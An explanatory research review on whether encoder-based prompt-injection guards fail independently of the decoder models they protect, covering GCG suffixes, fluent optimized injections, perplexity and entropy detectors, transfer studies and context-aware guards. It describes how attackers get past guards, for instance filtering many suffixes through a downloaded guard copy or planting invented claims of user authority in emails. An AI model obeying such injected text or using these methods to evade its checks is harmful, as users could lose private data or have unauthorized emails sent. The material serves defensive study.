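# Optimized suffixes and fluent prompt injections: whether a guard of a different architecture fails independently of the model it protects

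## Guards, targets and two kinds of injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) at a time. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one long text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions. Someone who can write part of the material can therefore try to insert instructions of their own.

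Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a supplier's email about a delivery date. The last line of the email, in white letters on a white background, tells any AI system to answer in a different language. The model reads this line, which the user never sees. If the summary comes back in the wrong language, the injection has worked. This injection is a nuisance at most, but the same mechanism can do more harm when the assistant has tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaking private data, deleting files and sending unauthorized emails as possible harms.

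Many developers respond by putting a second model, usually a much smaller one, in front of the first. This guard scores the email before it reaches the assistant's own model, the target. The application blocks the email if the score is high and otherwise passes it on unchanged. In the standard arrangement, which *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses as its system model, the guard receives a single input string, keeps no memory between requests and cannot see what the target does next.

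The guard and the target are often different kinds of neural network. Whether that difference adds any protection depends on what each does with a text and what kind of text the attacker sends.

### Injections are not jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is whoever wrote the email, web page or tool output that the model reads, and the user is the victim.

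Much of the research on optimized attack strings concerns jailbreaks, but some of the results should carry over to injections. The search for a string of tokens that pushes a model toward a chosen output works the same way whatever the output is, and it uses the same weights and vocabulary. But a jailbreak has to overcome refusal training, whereas an injection often contains an instruction that the target would readily follow if it came from the user, such as to translate or forward something. Jailbreaks also tend to be standalone prompts, while an injection is surrounded by innocent text in a document.

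Guards miss the two kinds of injection at very different rates. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested the two small guards in Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from the security company Protect AI. At one fixed setting, the larger Meta guard missed 1% of a set of jailbreak prompts but 69% of instructions that Biswas had appended to emails and tables to change the form of the target's answer. Protect AI's detector missed 14% and 69%. The 14% probably understates how often it misses jailbreaks. In its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, Protect AI states that the detector does not catch jailbreaks at all, but lists among the detector's training data the same public jailbreak collection that Biswas used for the test.

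Meta also changed its labels between versions. *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the page for its first guard, gives a sample text for each label. The "jailbreak" is a demand to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt, and the "injection" is a casual aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the injection label in the second version because the objective was "too broad to be useful", according to the newer model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. That card restricts "malicious" to texts that explicitly try to override prior instructions. The product aside doesn't explicitly override anything, but it is still an injection in the ordinary sense, since it redirects the model from its user's task. A guard that lets it through is arguably doing what Meta built it to do. Some of the misses that researchers count against Prompt Guard 2 are texts of this kind.

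### How a guard turns text into a score

Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 are encoders. An encoder is a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) that processes a whole text in both directions and outputs a label or a vector, whereas a chat model outputs more text. Protect AI fine-tuned Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base on English examples to output 0 for benign text and 1 for injections. Meta built the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 from mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative, and the 22-million-parameter version from a smaller DeBERTa.

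The email becomes a score like this. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The encoder computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for every token, and since it works in both directions the vector of a word near the start already reflects words near the end. The model then condenses all these vectors into one, either by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special marker that stands at the start of the input. A last linear layer turns that one vector into two numbers, $b$ for benign and $m$ for malicious, and the softmax function turns the pair into a probability:

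$$p = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+e^{b}}$$

If $m$ and $b$ are equal, $p$ is 0.5. If $m$ is two more than $b$, $p$ is about 0.88, and if $m$ is four less, $p$ is about 0.02. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) treat an encoder with a single linear layer on top as the usual off-the-shelf design and use it as the baseline for their own more elaborate guards.

The developer fine-tunes the guard on labelled examples until it separates attacks from benign texts, without writing a rule for what counts as an attack. A high score therefore means that a text resembles the attacks in the training data in whatever features distinguished them from the benign texts there. Those features may or may not be what makes them attacks.

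Prompt Guard 2 also handles only 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer inputs and scan the parts in parallel. Biswas instead truncated inputs at 512 tokens and put the injected instruction at the end of the document, so the instruction would never have reached the encoder guards in any document longer than that.

A guard can also be a decoder, a transformer that reads left to right and generates text, as most chat models do. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are decoders that their developers fine-tuned to write out a safety label. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) describes these guards as slow because they have several billion parameters, though its own comparison covers harmful outputs of chat models, not injections. An LLM judge is a general-purpose decoder that has not been fine-tuned as a guard and is asked in a prompt whether the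 input contains an injection. Biswas put this question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token to get a score between 0 and 1, like the encoder's.

Judges can be considerably better than encoders at detecting attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared the three types of guard by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks a guard finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Protect AI's encoder scored 0.35, a decoder fine-tuned for safety work 0.80, and a judge running on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 0.84. These scores come from one collection of attacks and could be very different on another. Encoders stay in use largely because they need little compute. Meta measured the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 at 92 and 19 milliseconds for a full 512 tokens on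 a data-centre GPU. Another drawback of judges is that they follow instructions, so an attacker can put a sentence in the email that addresses the judge.

### How the target differs from its guard

The target in the email example is a decoder. Its developer trained it first to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions. An encoder guard instead learns first to restore or spot altered tokens using the text on both sides of them, and then to sort texts into two classes using the labelled examples of attacks.

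Guards and targets also differ in size, though the guards' names understate how large they are. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue page for the first version, lists 86 million parameters in the network itself and another 192 million in the lookup table that holds a vector for each vocabulary entry, so the table makes up more than two-thirds of the model. The targets in Biswas's experiments had 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

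None of these contrasts has to hold when the guard is an LLM judge. Biswas's judge and one of the two targets were the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different prompts. In practice, "a guard of a different architecture" means an encoder guarding a decoder.

The last difference is the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* lists three common methods. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. BERT, the 2018 encoder from which most later ones descend, uses WordPiece, a variant that prefers pairs occurring together more often than chance would predict. T5, an older Google model, uses Unigram, which starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it.

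The differences begin even before those methods set to work, with the rough cut into word-like chunks. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* runs the sentence "Hello, how are you?" through several tokenizers, with an accidental second space before "you". The BERT tokenizer cuts at spaces and punctuation and throws the spaces away, which leaves six pieces:

`Hello` `,` `how` `are` `you` `?`

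The GPT-2 tokenizer keeps each space as part of the piece that follows (written here as an underscore), so the stray one becomes a piece of its own and there are seven:

`Hello` `,` `_how` `_are` `_` `_you` `?`

A person would read these as the same sentence with a typing slip, but one model receives no trace of the slip and the other receives an extra symbol. If an attacker has tuned a string token by token against the target, the guard may receive quite different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. The tokenizer can also be a weak point of the guard itself, and Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer to resist attackers who insert spaces to break up telltale words.

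### Unreadable strings and fluent prose

A token-level injection contains a string found by an optimization algorithm. The best-known algorithm, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the target model's gradients, until the model is likely to give the output the attacker wants. The result usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. The search takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues report that a suffix of only 20 tokens takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in total. This is still practical on small open models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), a jailbreak study, generated 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each harmful request, by changing only the random seed.

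A natural-language injection is fluent prose written by a person or a language model. When it works, it works through its meaning, because the target treats the sentence in the email as something it should act on. Nasr and colleagues collected many such texts in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Optimized prose falls between natural-language injections and optimized suffixes. In one of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model proposes rewordings of an injection, a scoring step keeps the ones that come closest to succeeding, and the cycle repeats. Another attack also uses reinforcement learning to update the weights of the proposing model. Both are optimization, but they search through sentences, so the result stays readable. One text that got past Protect AI's detector reads like a dull notice about a company's record-keeping policy. Evidence that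 unreadable suffixes fail to transfer between models does not necessarily apply to such text.

### Thresholds and error rates

The application blocks an input if the guard's score $p$ is at least a chosen threshold $t$, and forwards it otherwise. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of attacks it forwards. Lowering $t$ reduces misses but adds false positives. False positives are fairly serious here because, as Shire and Kim point out, a blocked input never reaches the target, so nothing downstream can correct the mistake. One guard in their tests had an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training data but still blocked roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects.

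Biswas fixed each threshold at the level that 1% of benign prompts in a public collection scored above. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 that threshold was 0.004, so the application blocked some texts that the guard rated as more than 99% likely to be benign. It still let through 53% of the direct injections in the same collection. Meta reports a recall of 97.5% for the same model, also at 1% false positives, which is a miss rate of 2.5%. Both figures can be correct, because a miss rate depends on the set of attacks as well as the guard and the threshold, and Meta used a private set of jailbreaks while Biswas used a public set of injections.

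A threshold set at 1% false positives also gives that rate only on inputs like those used to set it. When Biswas kept the threshold fixed and switched from prompts to ordinary emails and tables, the false positive rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 rose from 1% to about 15%, and that of Protect AI's detector to 40%.

Misses concern the guard alone. On the target's side the corresponding figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the target do what the attacker wanted. End-to-end success is the share of attacks that pass the guard and also succeed on the target. Biswas measured all of these on 210 documents with an injected instruction, which each target had to summarize:

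| Larger Prompt Guard 2, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as target | Share of the 210 | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Guard misses the injection | 56% | 117 |
| Injection succeeds on the target with no guard in place | 41% | about 86 |
| Both (end-to-end success) | 25% | about 52 |

So the guard stopped about 34 of the 86 injections that would have worked. Many studies report only one of these rows. Shire and Kim deliberately leave out the target and count an attack as successful if it gets past the guard. Benchmarks of whole applications record the final outcome but don't show whether the guard or the target stopped a failed attack.

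### What the attacker can reach

All these rates depend on how much the attacker can find out about the two models. With access to a model's weights (white-box access), an attacker can compute gradients and run a search like GCG directly on that model. With query feedback, the attacker sends inputs and sees what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the model's scores from those who receive only its final output. The gap between them is large in practice, because a score shows whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. An attacker with neither weights nor query feedback has to prepare the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on a model that wasn't used to make it.

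An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Shire and Kim instead assume an attacker who draws from a fixed set of injections and learns nothing from the results. Their figures, like those in most guard evaluations, measure how well a guard handles attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

An attacker may also have more access to the guard, the smaller of the two models, than to the target. Protect AI and Meta publish the weights of their guards, so an attacker who guesses which one an application uses can use gradients to develop attacks on an exact copy, even if the target is a commercial model that returns only text. A developer can reduce this advantage by fine-tuning the guard privately, but how much depends on how well attacks transfer from the public version.

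### One text, two tests

Whatever the attacker's position, a single text must both score below the guard's threshold and pull the target away from its task. If the two models fail for unrelated reasons, a text tuned to beat one has no special advantage against the other, and even a mediocre guard is worth having. But if they fail for the same reasons, attacks that get past the guard are disproportionately likely to work on the target, so the guard protects less than its miss rate suggests.

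There are hints that architecture matters. In an injection experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an optimized suffix cut recall from 100% to 48% for a detector that uses the target's internal activations, but only from 62.5% to 60% for a separate encoder. However, the suffix did not target the encoder, and it was a token string, not prose. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a difference in architecture makes the two tests independent, and whether it still does so when the attacker writes in plain English.

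## The case that a guard of a different architecture protects

An attacker who makes a token-level injection by running GCG on the target model gets a string closely fitted to that model, and there is no obvious reason why it should also work on a guard of a different architecture. The experiments behind this argument for mixing architectures used jailbreaks almost exclusively, so they apply to injections only as far as suffixes behave the same way in both.

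### What GCG optimizes

GCG was introduced as a jailbreak method. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended a suffix to a harmful request and searched for the suffix tokens that made the target model most likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. They specified only the beginning because a request has many possible answers, and a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply. An attacker planting an instruction in the supplier's email would instead specify the first words of a reply that carries it out.

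A chat model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the opening and $x$ for everything the target receives, suffix included. GCG tries to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

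Suppose the opening has three tokens. A target that is about to refuse might assign a probability of 0.01 to the first token and, once that token is in place, 0.9 to each of the other two. The product is 0.0081 and the loss is 4.8. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.8, the product becomes 0.65 and the loss drops to 0.43.

The objective has no term for grammar or meaning, so an English sentence and a string of word fragments count as equally good if they give the same loss. Far more 20-token strings are gibberish than sentences, and the search usually ends on gibberish. But Zou and colleagues found legible phrases in some of their suffixes, including one that was more or less an instruction to begin the answer in the way the loss required.

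The loss is also computed on only one model. At each step, GCG uses the target's gradients to estimate how putting each token in the target's vocabulary at a given place in the suffix would change the loss. It then runs the target on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the best. A model with another tokenizer has a different vocabulary, so an attacker can't simply add its gradients to the target's. When Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that worked on several models, they optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models descended from Meta's first Llama.

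### Why the guard should be hard to fool by accident

The guard has its own tokenizer, so it may not receive the tokens that the search selected. It also scores the whole text, whereas GCG raises the probability of a few opening words in the protected model's reply. The search therefore does not favour suffixes that lower the guard's score, although some will do so by chance.

In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, the suffix's success on other chat models rose during the first half of the optimization and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slightly. They took this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

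The argument also suggests that the guard and the target may fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The suffix is a jumble of fragments unlike ordinary email, and the guard's developer may have included similar jumbles among the labelled attacks. If so, the suffix tends to raise the guard's score. An injection in plain prose might pass the guard but fail on the target, and adding a suffix to make it work on the target would then cause the guard to catch it. If a guard misses 10% of attacks and 80% of attacks work on the target, independence predicts that 8% will succeed end to end. On this argument the true figure should be lower, because the attacks that work best on the target are the ones the guard catches most easily.

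An encoder meets these premises better than an LLM judge, which may run on the same model as the target.

The weakest premise is that strange text raises the guard's score. A classifier can give almost any output on text unlike its training data, including a confident "benign", so the premise has to be tested by experiment.

### Strangeness as a signal

The simplest way to measure strangeness is perplexity. A language model reads the text and assigns each token $x_t$ a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

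$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter blocks every input whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

GCG prompts have very high perplexity. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compute the perplexity of jailbreaks made for three open chat models. The GCG prompts scored about 1,530, 460 and 1,030, while a well-known jailbreak written by hand scored 23.

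The tested filter comes from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Its threshold depends on a collection of harmful requests in plain English, without suffixes. With the filter in place, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna-7B, from 98% to 41% on Guanaco-7B and from 45% to zero on Llama-2-7B. These are historical results on small models from 2023, and even then a good share of the attacks got past the filter on two of the three.

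Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 defences on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. The perplexity filter flagged 9% of the attacks, and the published precision implies that it also blocked about 10% of the benign prompts. Few developers could use the filter at a setting that blocks so many benign prompts. On a second collection, which contained no GCG prompts, it flagged 0.3% of the attacks. This pattern fits a filter that detects jumbled text and misses other attacks.

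Perplexity is an average, so a long document can hide an injected suffix, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with jailbreaks. For example, a suffix of 20 tokens might have a perplexity of 20,000 on its own. After a request of 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole text has a perplexity of about 630, which is easy to spot. In an email with 480 ordinary tokens, the same suffix raises the total from 20 to only about 26. A filter for documents therefore has to compute perplexity over short windows and use the highest value. That catches the suffix, but it also picks up anything else in the email that is locally improbable, such as a tracking number or a line in another language.

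Perplexity filters don't show that architecture matters either, since GPT-2, which computes the perplexity, is a decoder like the target models. When the filter works, it does so because the text is improbable under language models in general, and a second decoder can measure that about as well as any other model.

### Strings that break when reworded

If a suffix depends on its exact tokens, any step that changes the tokens should make it fail. Liu and colleagues also tested this, with a comparison that isolates the effect of readability fairly well. Their attack, AutoDAN, uses the same loss as GCG but searches differently. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote, recombines sentences from many variants, swaps words for near-synonyms, and keeps the versions with the lowest loss. Its candidates all consist of more or less ordinary sentences, so the result is readable even though the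 loss doesn't reward readability.

They took 100 harmful requests and attacked Vicuna-7B with both methods. Then they put GPT-3.5 in front of Vicuna to paraphrase each prompt before it arrived:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | No defence | Paraphrased input | Vicuna after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97% | 6% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 68% | 93% |

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually dropped the GCG suffix when paraphrasing, because it looked like garbage, but kept the meaning of AutoDAN's prompts. As the last column shows, training Vicuna itself on attack examples hardly helped against either method, so putting a second model in front of the target protected it against GCG far better than that training did.

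The exact percentages call for some caution because an attack counted as a success if the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so even an off-topic answer could count. Work following Zou and colleagues widely adopted this rule, and Jain and colleagues also used it. In a separate check on 50 answers, the phrase list gave the same verdict as a five-person panel in 76% of cases. The rule is too crude to distinguish 94% from 97%, but its errors can't explain the gap between 6% and 68%.

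However, a paraphraser isn't a guard, because it rewrites the input and blocks nothing. The test shows that a GCG suffix needs its exact tokens to work on the target, which supports the premise that the suffix is closely fitted to that model. It doesn't measure what score a classifier would give the suffix. The paraphraser was also a decoder, as before.

### Guards that have learned what suffixes look like

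The best evidence for the argument would be encoder guards catching GCG suffixes made against a decoder. Zizzo and colleagues' benchmark comes closest. They made about 520 GCG prompts against Vicuna-13B, a decoder, and mixed them with ten other collections of attacks, including role-play jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt. They also fine-tuned three small classifiers on 80% of the data. The table compares these classifiers with three guards from other developers on the remaining data. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision.

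| Guard | Type | Attacks detected | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the benchmark | Encoder | 96% | 0.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned for the benchmark | Encoder | 92% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned for the benchmark | Decoder | 86% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (IBM) | Decoder | 92% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | Decoder | 73% | 0.8% |
| Protect AI's detector | Encoder | 22% | 0.6% |

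A supporter of mixed architectures would point to the first two rows. An encoder of ordinary size, trained on the right examples, caught nearly all the attacks and blocked very few benign prompts, using a small fraction of the compute the large decoders needed.

Zizzo and colleagues report that a guard's performance on their benchmark varies a great deal with the style of jailbreak. They don't claim that guards generally detect GCG suffixes, and we can't tell from the overall detection rates whether they do, because GCG prompts make up only about 6% of the attacks in the test. Protect AI's detector, for example, caught roughly 400 of the 1,844 attacks, which could include all of the hundred or so GCG prompts or none of them.

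The three fine-tuned classifiers also had the advantage of being trained on GCG prompts generated against the same target. That is reasonable for a developer to do, but it shows at most that a classifier can learn to recognize these suffixes. DeBERTa still caught 91% of the attacks in the second collection, but that collection contained no GCG prompts, so it doesn't test how the classifier would handle unfamiliar kinds of suffixes.

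A bigger problem in applying these results to injections is that a jailbreak prompt contains the harmful request as well as the suffix. The training data included essentially the same requests without any suffix, also labelled as malicious, so a classifier could flag a GCG prompt for its dangerous request and ignore the suffix. An injection that tells an assistant to forward an email contains no obviously dangerous request, so the guard has to rely on the suffix or on an instruction appearing where none should. High detection rates on GCG jailbreaks probably overstate how well the same guards would detect token-level injections.

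### Optimized text that reads well

Since 2023, attackers have had methods that optimize a prompt for both jailbreaking and fluency. These methods make perplexity filters much less useful, but recent work suggests that the prompts they produce are still unusual in some ways, so a guard might still detect them.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested detection on 1,012 prompts with optimized suffixes from five attack methods, most of them fluent, and 1,012 benign prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt then distinguished the two groups no better than chance.

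Their detector uses entropy instead, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token before that token arrives:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The entropy sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero if one continuation is almost certain and large if many are plausible. An optimizer that has to stay fluent needs places where many tokens would read naturally, because it has a real choice only there. This would explain why fluent suffixes often have slightly raised entropy throughout, even when no single token stands out.

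To pick up a small but persistent rise, the detector adds it up. It takes the entropies over the application's fixed system prompt as a baseline and converts each later entropy into $Z_t$, the distance from the baseline's median in units of its typical spread. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

If $Z_t$ alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the total $W_t$ never exceeds 0.5. If $Z_t$ stays at 0.5 for 20 tokens, the total reaches 10. The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ crosses a threshold.

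On Llama-2-7B, this gave an F1 of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best version of windowed perplexity. Across six open chat models, the margin ranged from almost zero to 0.08. The running total seems to matter more than the entropy, because a running total of token probabilities, from which perplexity is computed, gave an F1 of 0.87 on Llama-2-7B.

These are respectable numbers for so hard a test, but they are far from what a deployed guard needs. About a fifth of the detector's alarms on Llama-2-7B fell on benign prompts, which with equal numbers of both kinds means that it flagged roughly a fifth of all the benign prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold without one attack method and then tested on that method. In this test the advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared, with average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49 against 0.47 to 0.51. (The drop from 0.82 looks worse than it is,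 because a single method supplies far fewer attacks for the same number of benign prompts, and that alone lowers F1.)

The result suggests that optimization leaves a trace in fluent text that a guard might learn to detect. But the detector uses the target's own probabilities, so the result shows that the trace appears in the target's outputs but does not establish whether an encoder with another tokenizer could detect it. The experiment also covers only suffixes at the end of a user's prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injections in retrieved documents to future work. Those may be harder to detect, because entropy can also shift within a benign email, for example where a greeting is followed by a table of part numbers.

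### What this case needs to be true

The argument applies to an application only if attackers use optimized suffixes, and none of these studies measures how often they do. In 2023 Zou and colleagues described manual trickery as the main way people attack chat models, though they expected automated attacks to be faster and more effective. Readable prompts can also take less time to produce than jumbled ones. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues needed about 920 seconds per prompt for GCG, which produces jumbled text, and about 715 for AutoDAN, which produces readable text. An attacker who suspects a guard can therefore save time by switching to readable text. The next step, a search through prose that takes the guard into account, needs no token-level gradients.

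This protection also depends on the attacker optimizing against the target alone. Zou and colleagues doubted in their original paper that attackers would keep doing so. Researchers had tried the same defence on image classifiers years earlier, putting a detector in front of the classifier, and every such detector failed once attackers optimized against both models together. Zou and colleagues expected the joint attack to be about as easy on text.

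Optimizing a suffix against both models may be somewhat harder when the guard is an encoder, because the two sets of gradients refer to different vocabularies. But an attacker with a copy of the guard doesn't need its gradients. GCG gives a different suffix for every random seed, so the attacker can run each one through the guard and keep those it misses. If the guard catches 95% of the suffixes that work on the target, an attacker who generates a hundred of them will still have about five that get past the guard.

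Researchers have already attacked the guard and the model it protects together. Some of the GCG suffixes in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's collection were also optimized to lower the probability that Llama Guard would call the prompt unsafe. On a stream of prompts that included such suffixes, the first version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks and the second caught 67%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute some of the misses to the suffixes aimed at Llama Guard. Llama Guard is a decoder, so the figures don't carry over directly to an encoder, but the weights of the best-known encoder guards are also public. For an attacker who has downloaded them, a different tokenizer probably adds only some computing time, and keeping the guard's weights private may matter more than its architecture.

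## The case that fluent injections pass both models

An optimized suffix can fail to fool the guard because it is fitted too closely to another model, but an injection in ordinary prose isn't fitted to any particular model. Suppose the supplier's email ends by asking for a copy of the delivery schedule to be sent to a second address. That request means the same thing however a tokenizer splits it, and any model that can handle the user's email can understand it. Many honest emails contain similar requests, so the guard has little reason to give this one a high score. Ordinary business prose is usually both clear to the target and unremarkable to the guard, so the attacker doesn't need to find a rare string that happens to defeat two unrelated networks.

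If this is right, it makes little difference whether the guard is an encoder or a decoder. But the argument depends on different targets responding similarly to the same prose, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Fluent injections on other targets

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an AI assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. After each failure, a judge model reported how the assistant had understood the email, and the attacker revised it, up to 15 times in each of three runs. Against an assistant that also ran on Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without this revision. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the best emails, unchanged, to three other models.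 The emails worked in 92.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. Many of them contained an invented earlier message from the user, which the assistant had no way to check.

Other experiments found much less transfer. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that hijacked one web agent on a task also hijacked another agent on the same task. The average was 82.5% for injections that had worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, but only 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, a weaker one. Injections that work on a weak model often work only on other weak models.

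An injection's style also affects how well it works. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) examined instructions hidden in scientific papers to raise AI reviewers' ratings. Overt commands that worked very well on a DeepSeek reviewer raised GPT-5's rating by only 0.15 points, while prompts that cast the reviewer in a sympathetic role raised it by 1.04 points.

The clearest evidence against the assumption is in *CounterSteer* (2026), which replayed injections that people had written against other models in a public challenge. Only 105 of 1,537, about 7%, worked on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with no defence in place. In 73% of the failures, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it, and it almost never ignored the injection without mentioning it. So gpt-oss understood these injections but didn't obey them, which shows that a model is much more likely to understand an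 injection written for another model than to obey it.

An attacker can also reuse the method that produced an injection. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning against GPT-5.6 Terra, and the model then succeeded against six other targets without further training. Before the reinforcement learning, it had failed completely against five of the six. The model writes a new injection for each case, so the result doesn't show that any single text works on every target, but an attacker doesn't need one that does.

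### A guard that doesn't know the user's task

The claim about guards is better supported, because in the standard arrangement the guard sees only the email, and whether the email is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. Suppose a supplier's email asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to a second address. Sending it may be appropriate if the user told the assistant to handle the supplier's requests, but the same email is an injection if the user asked only for a summary.

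Let $q$ be the probability that the guard blocks this email. Since the input is the same, $q$ can't depend on what the user asked for. The miss rate on the malicious occurrences is $1-q$ and the false positive rate on the legitimate ones is $q$, so

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false positive rate} = (1-q) + q = 1$$

For texts of this kind, a coin toss does as well as the guard, and neither better training nor a different architecture can reduce the sum of the guard's miss rate and false-alarm rate. A guard with a fixed threshold gives these texts the same verdict every time. If a company's assistants process 1,000 such emails a month and an attacker wrote five of them, the guard either lets all five through or blocks the 995 honest ones.

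Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a similar result for the assistant itself, which does know the user's task. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, including who sends it and under what authority. An assistant that can't verify a claim of authority has to act on it with the same probability whether it is true or false. Raising that probability lets more attacks succeed, and lowering it makes the assistant ignore more genuine approvals. They note that the theorem doesn't prove that such unverifiable claims always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can check. A guard is worse off, since it can't even compare the email with the task.

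They also tested this on Meta's guards with 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which either claims that the assistant already has authority to act or makes a neutral request. Neither email uses phrases like "ignore all instructions". They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign text, where 0.5 is chance. The first Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

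These scores overstate the guards' weakness. When the user had authorized only reading, Llama-3.3-70B sent an email in response to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the clause that the guards missed barely changed what the target did. Meta also designed Prompt Guard 2 to catch only explicit overrides. The experiment shows that these guards can't recognize an unfounded claim of authority, but it doesn't show that they miss the attacks that work. The guards also have trouble with plainer injections. Biswas found that a harmless-sounding instruction embedded in a document scored 0.070 on Protect AI's detector and 0.005 on the larger Prompt Guard 2.

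The obvious remedy is to tell the guard what the user asked for. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small guard that does this and scores a document sentence by sentence. An encoder $\phi$ turns text into a vector. For the user's request $q$ and a document $s$, the guard represents sentence $s_j$ by two vectors joined end to end:

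$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(s_j)\;;\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\;\big]$$

Here $s_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The second vector measures how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document, so a sentence that is harmless on its own can still stand out as unrelated to the task. A small classifier scores $x_j$, and the application removes the sentences that score too high and passes on the rest.

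The developers tested the new guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses simulated tools to do office tasks and some of the data it retrieves contains injections. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded 52.5% of the time without a guard, 49.7% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% with the new guard. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 57.6% of its tasks with the new guard, down from 65.8% without a guard. The developers generated the guard's training data from examples in three parts of AgentDojo, which probably helped. But the new guard also cut attack success from 35.1% to 8.6% on a harder benchmark with unfamiliar tools and tasks.

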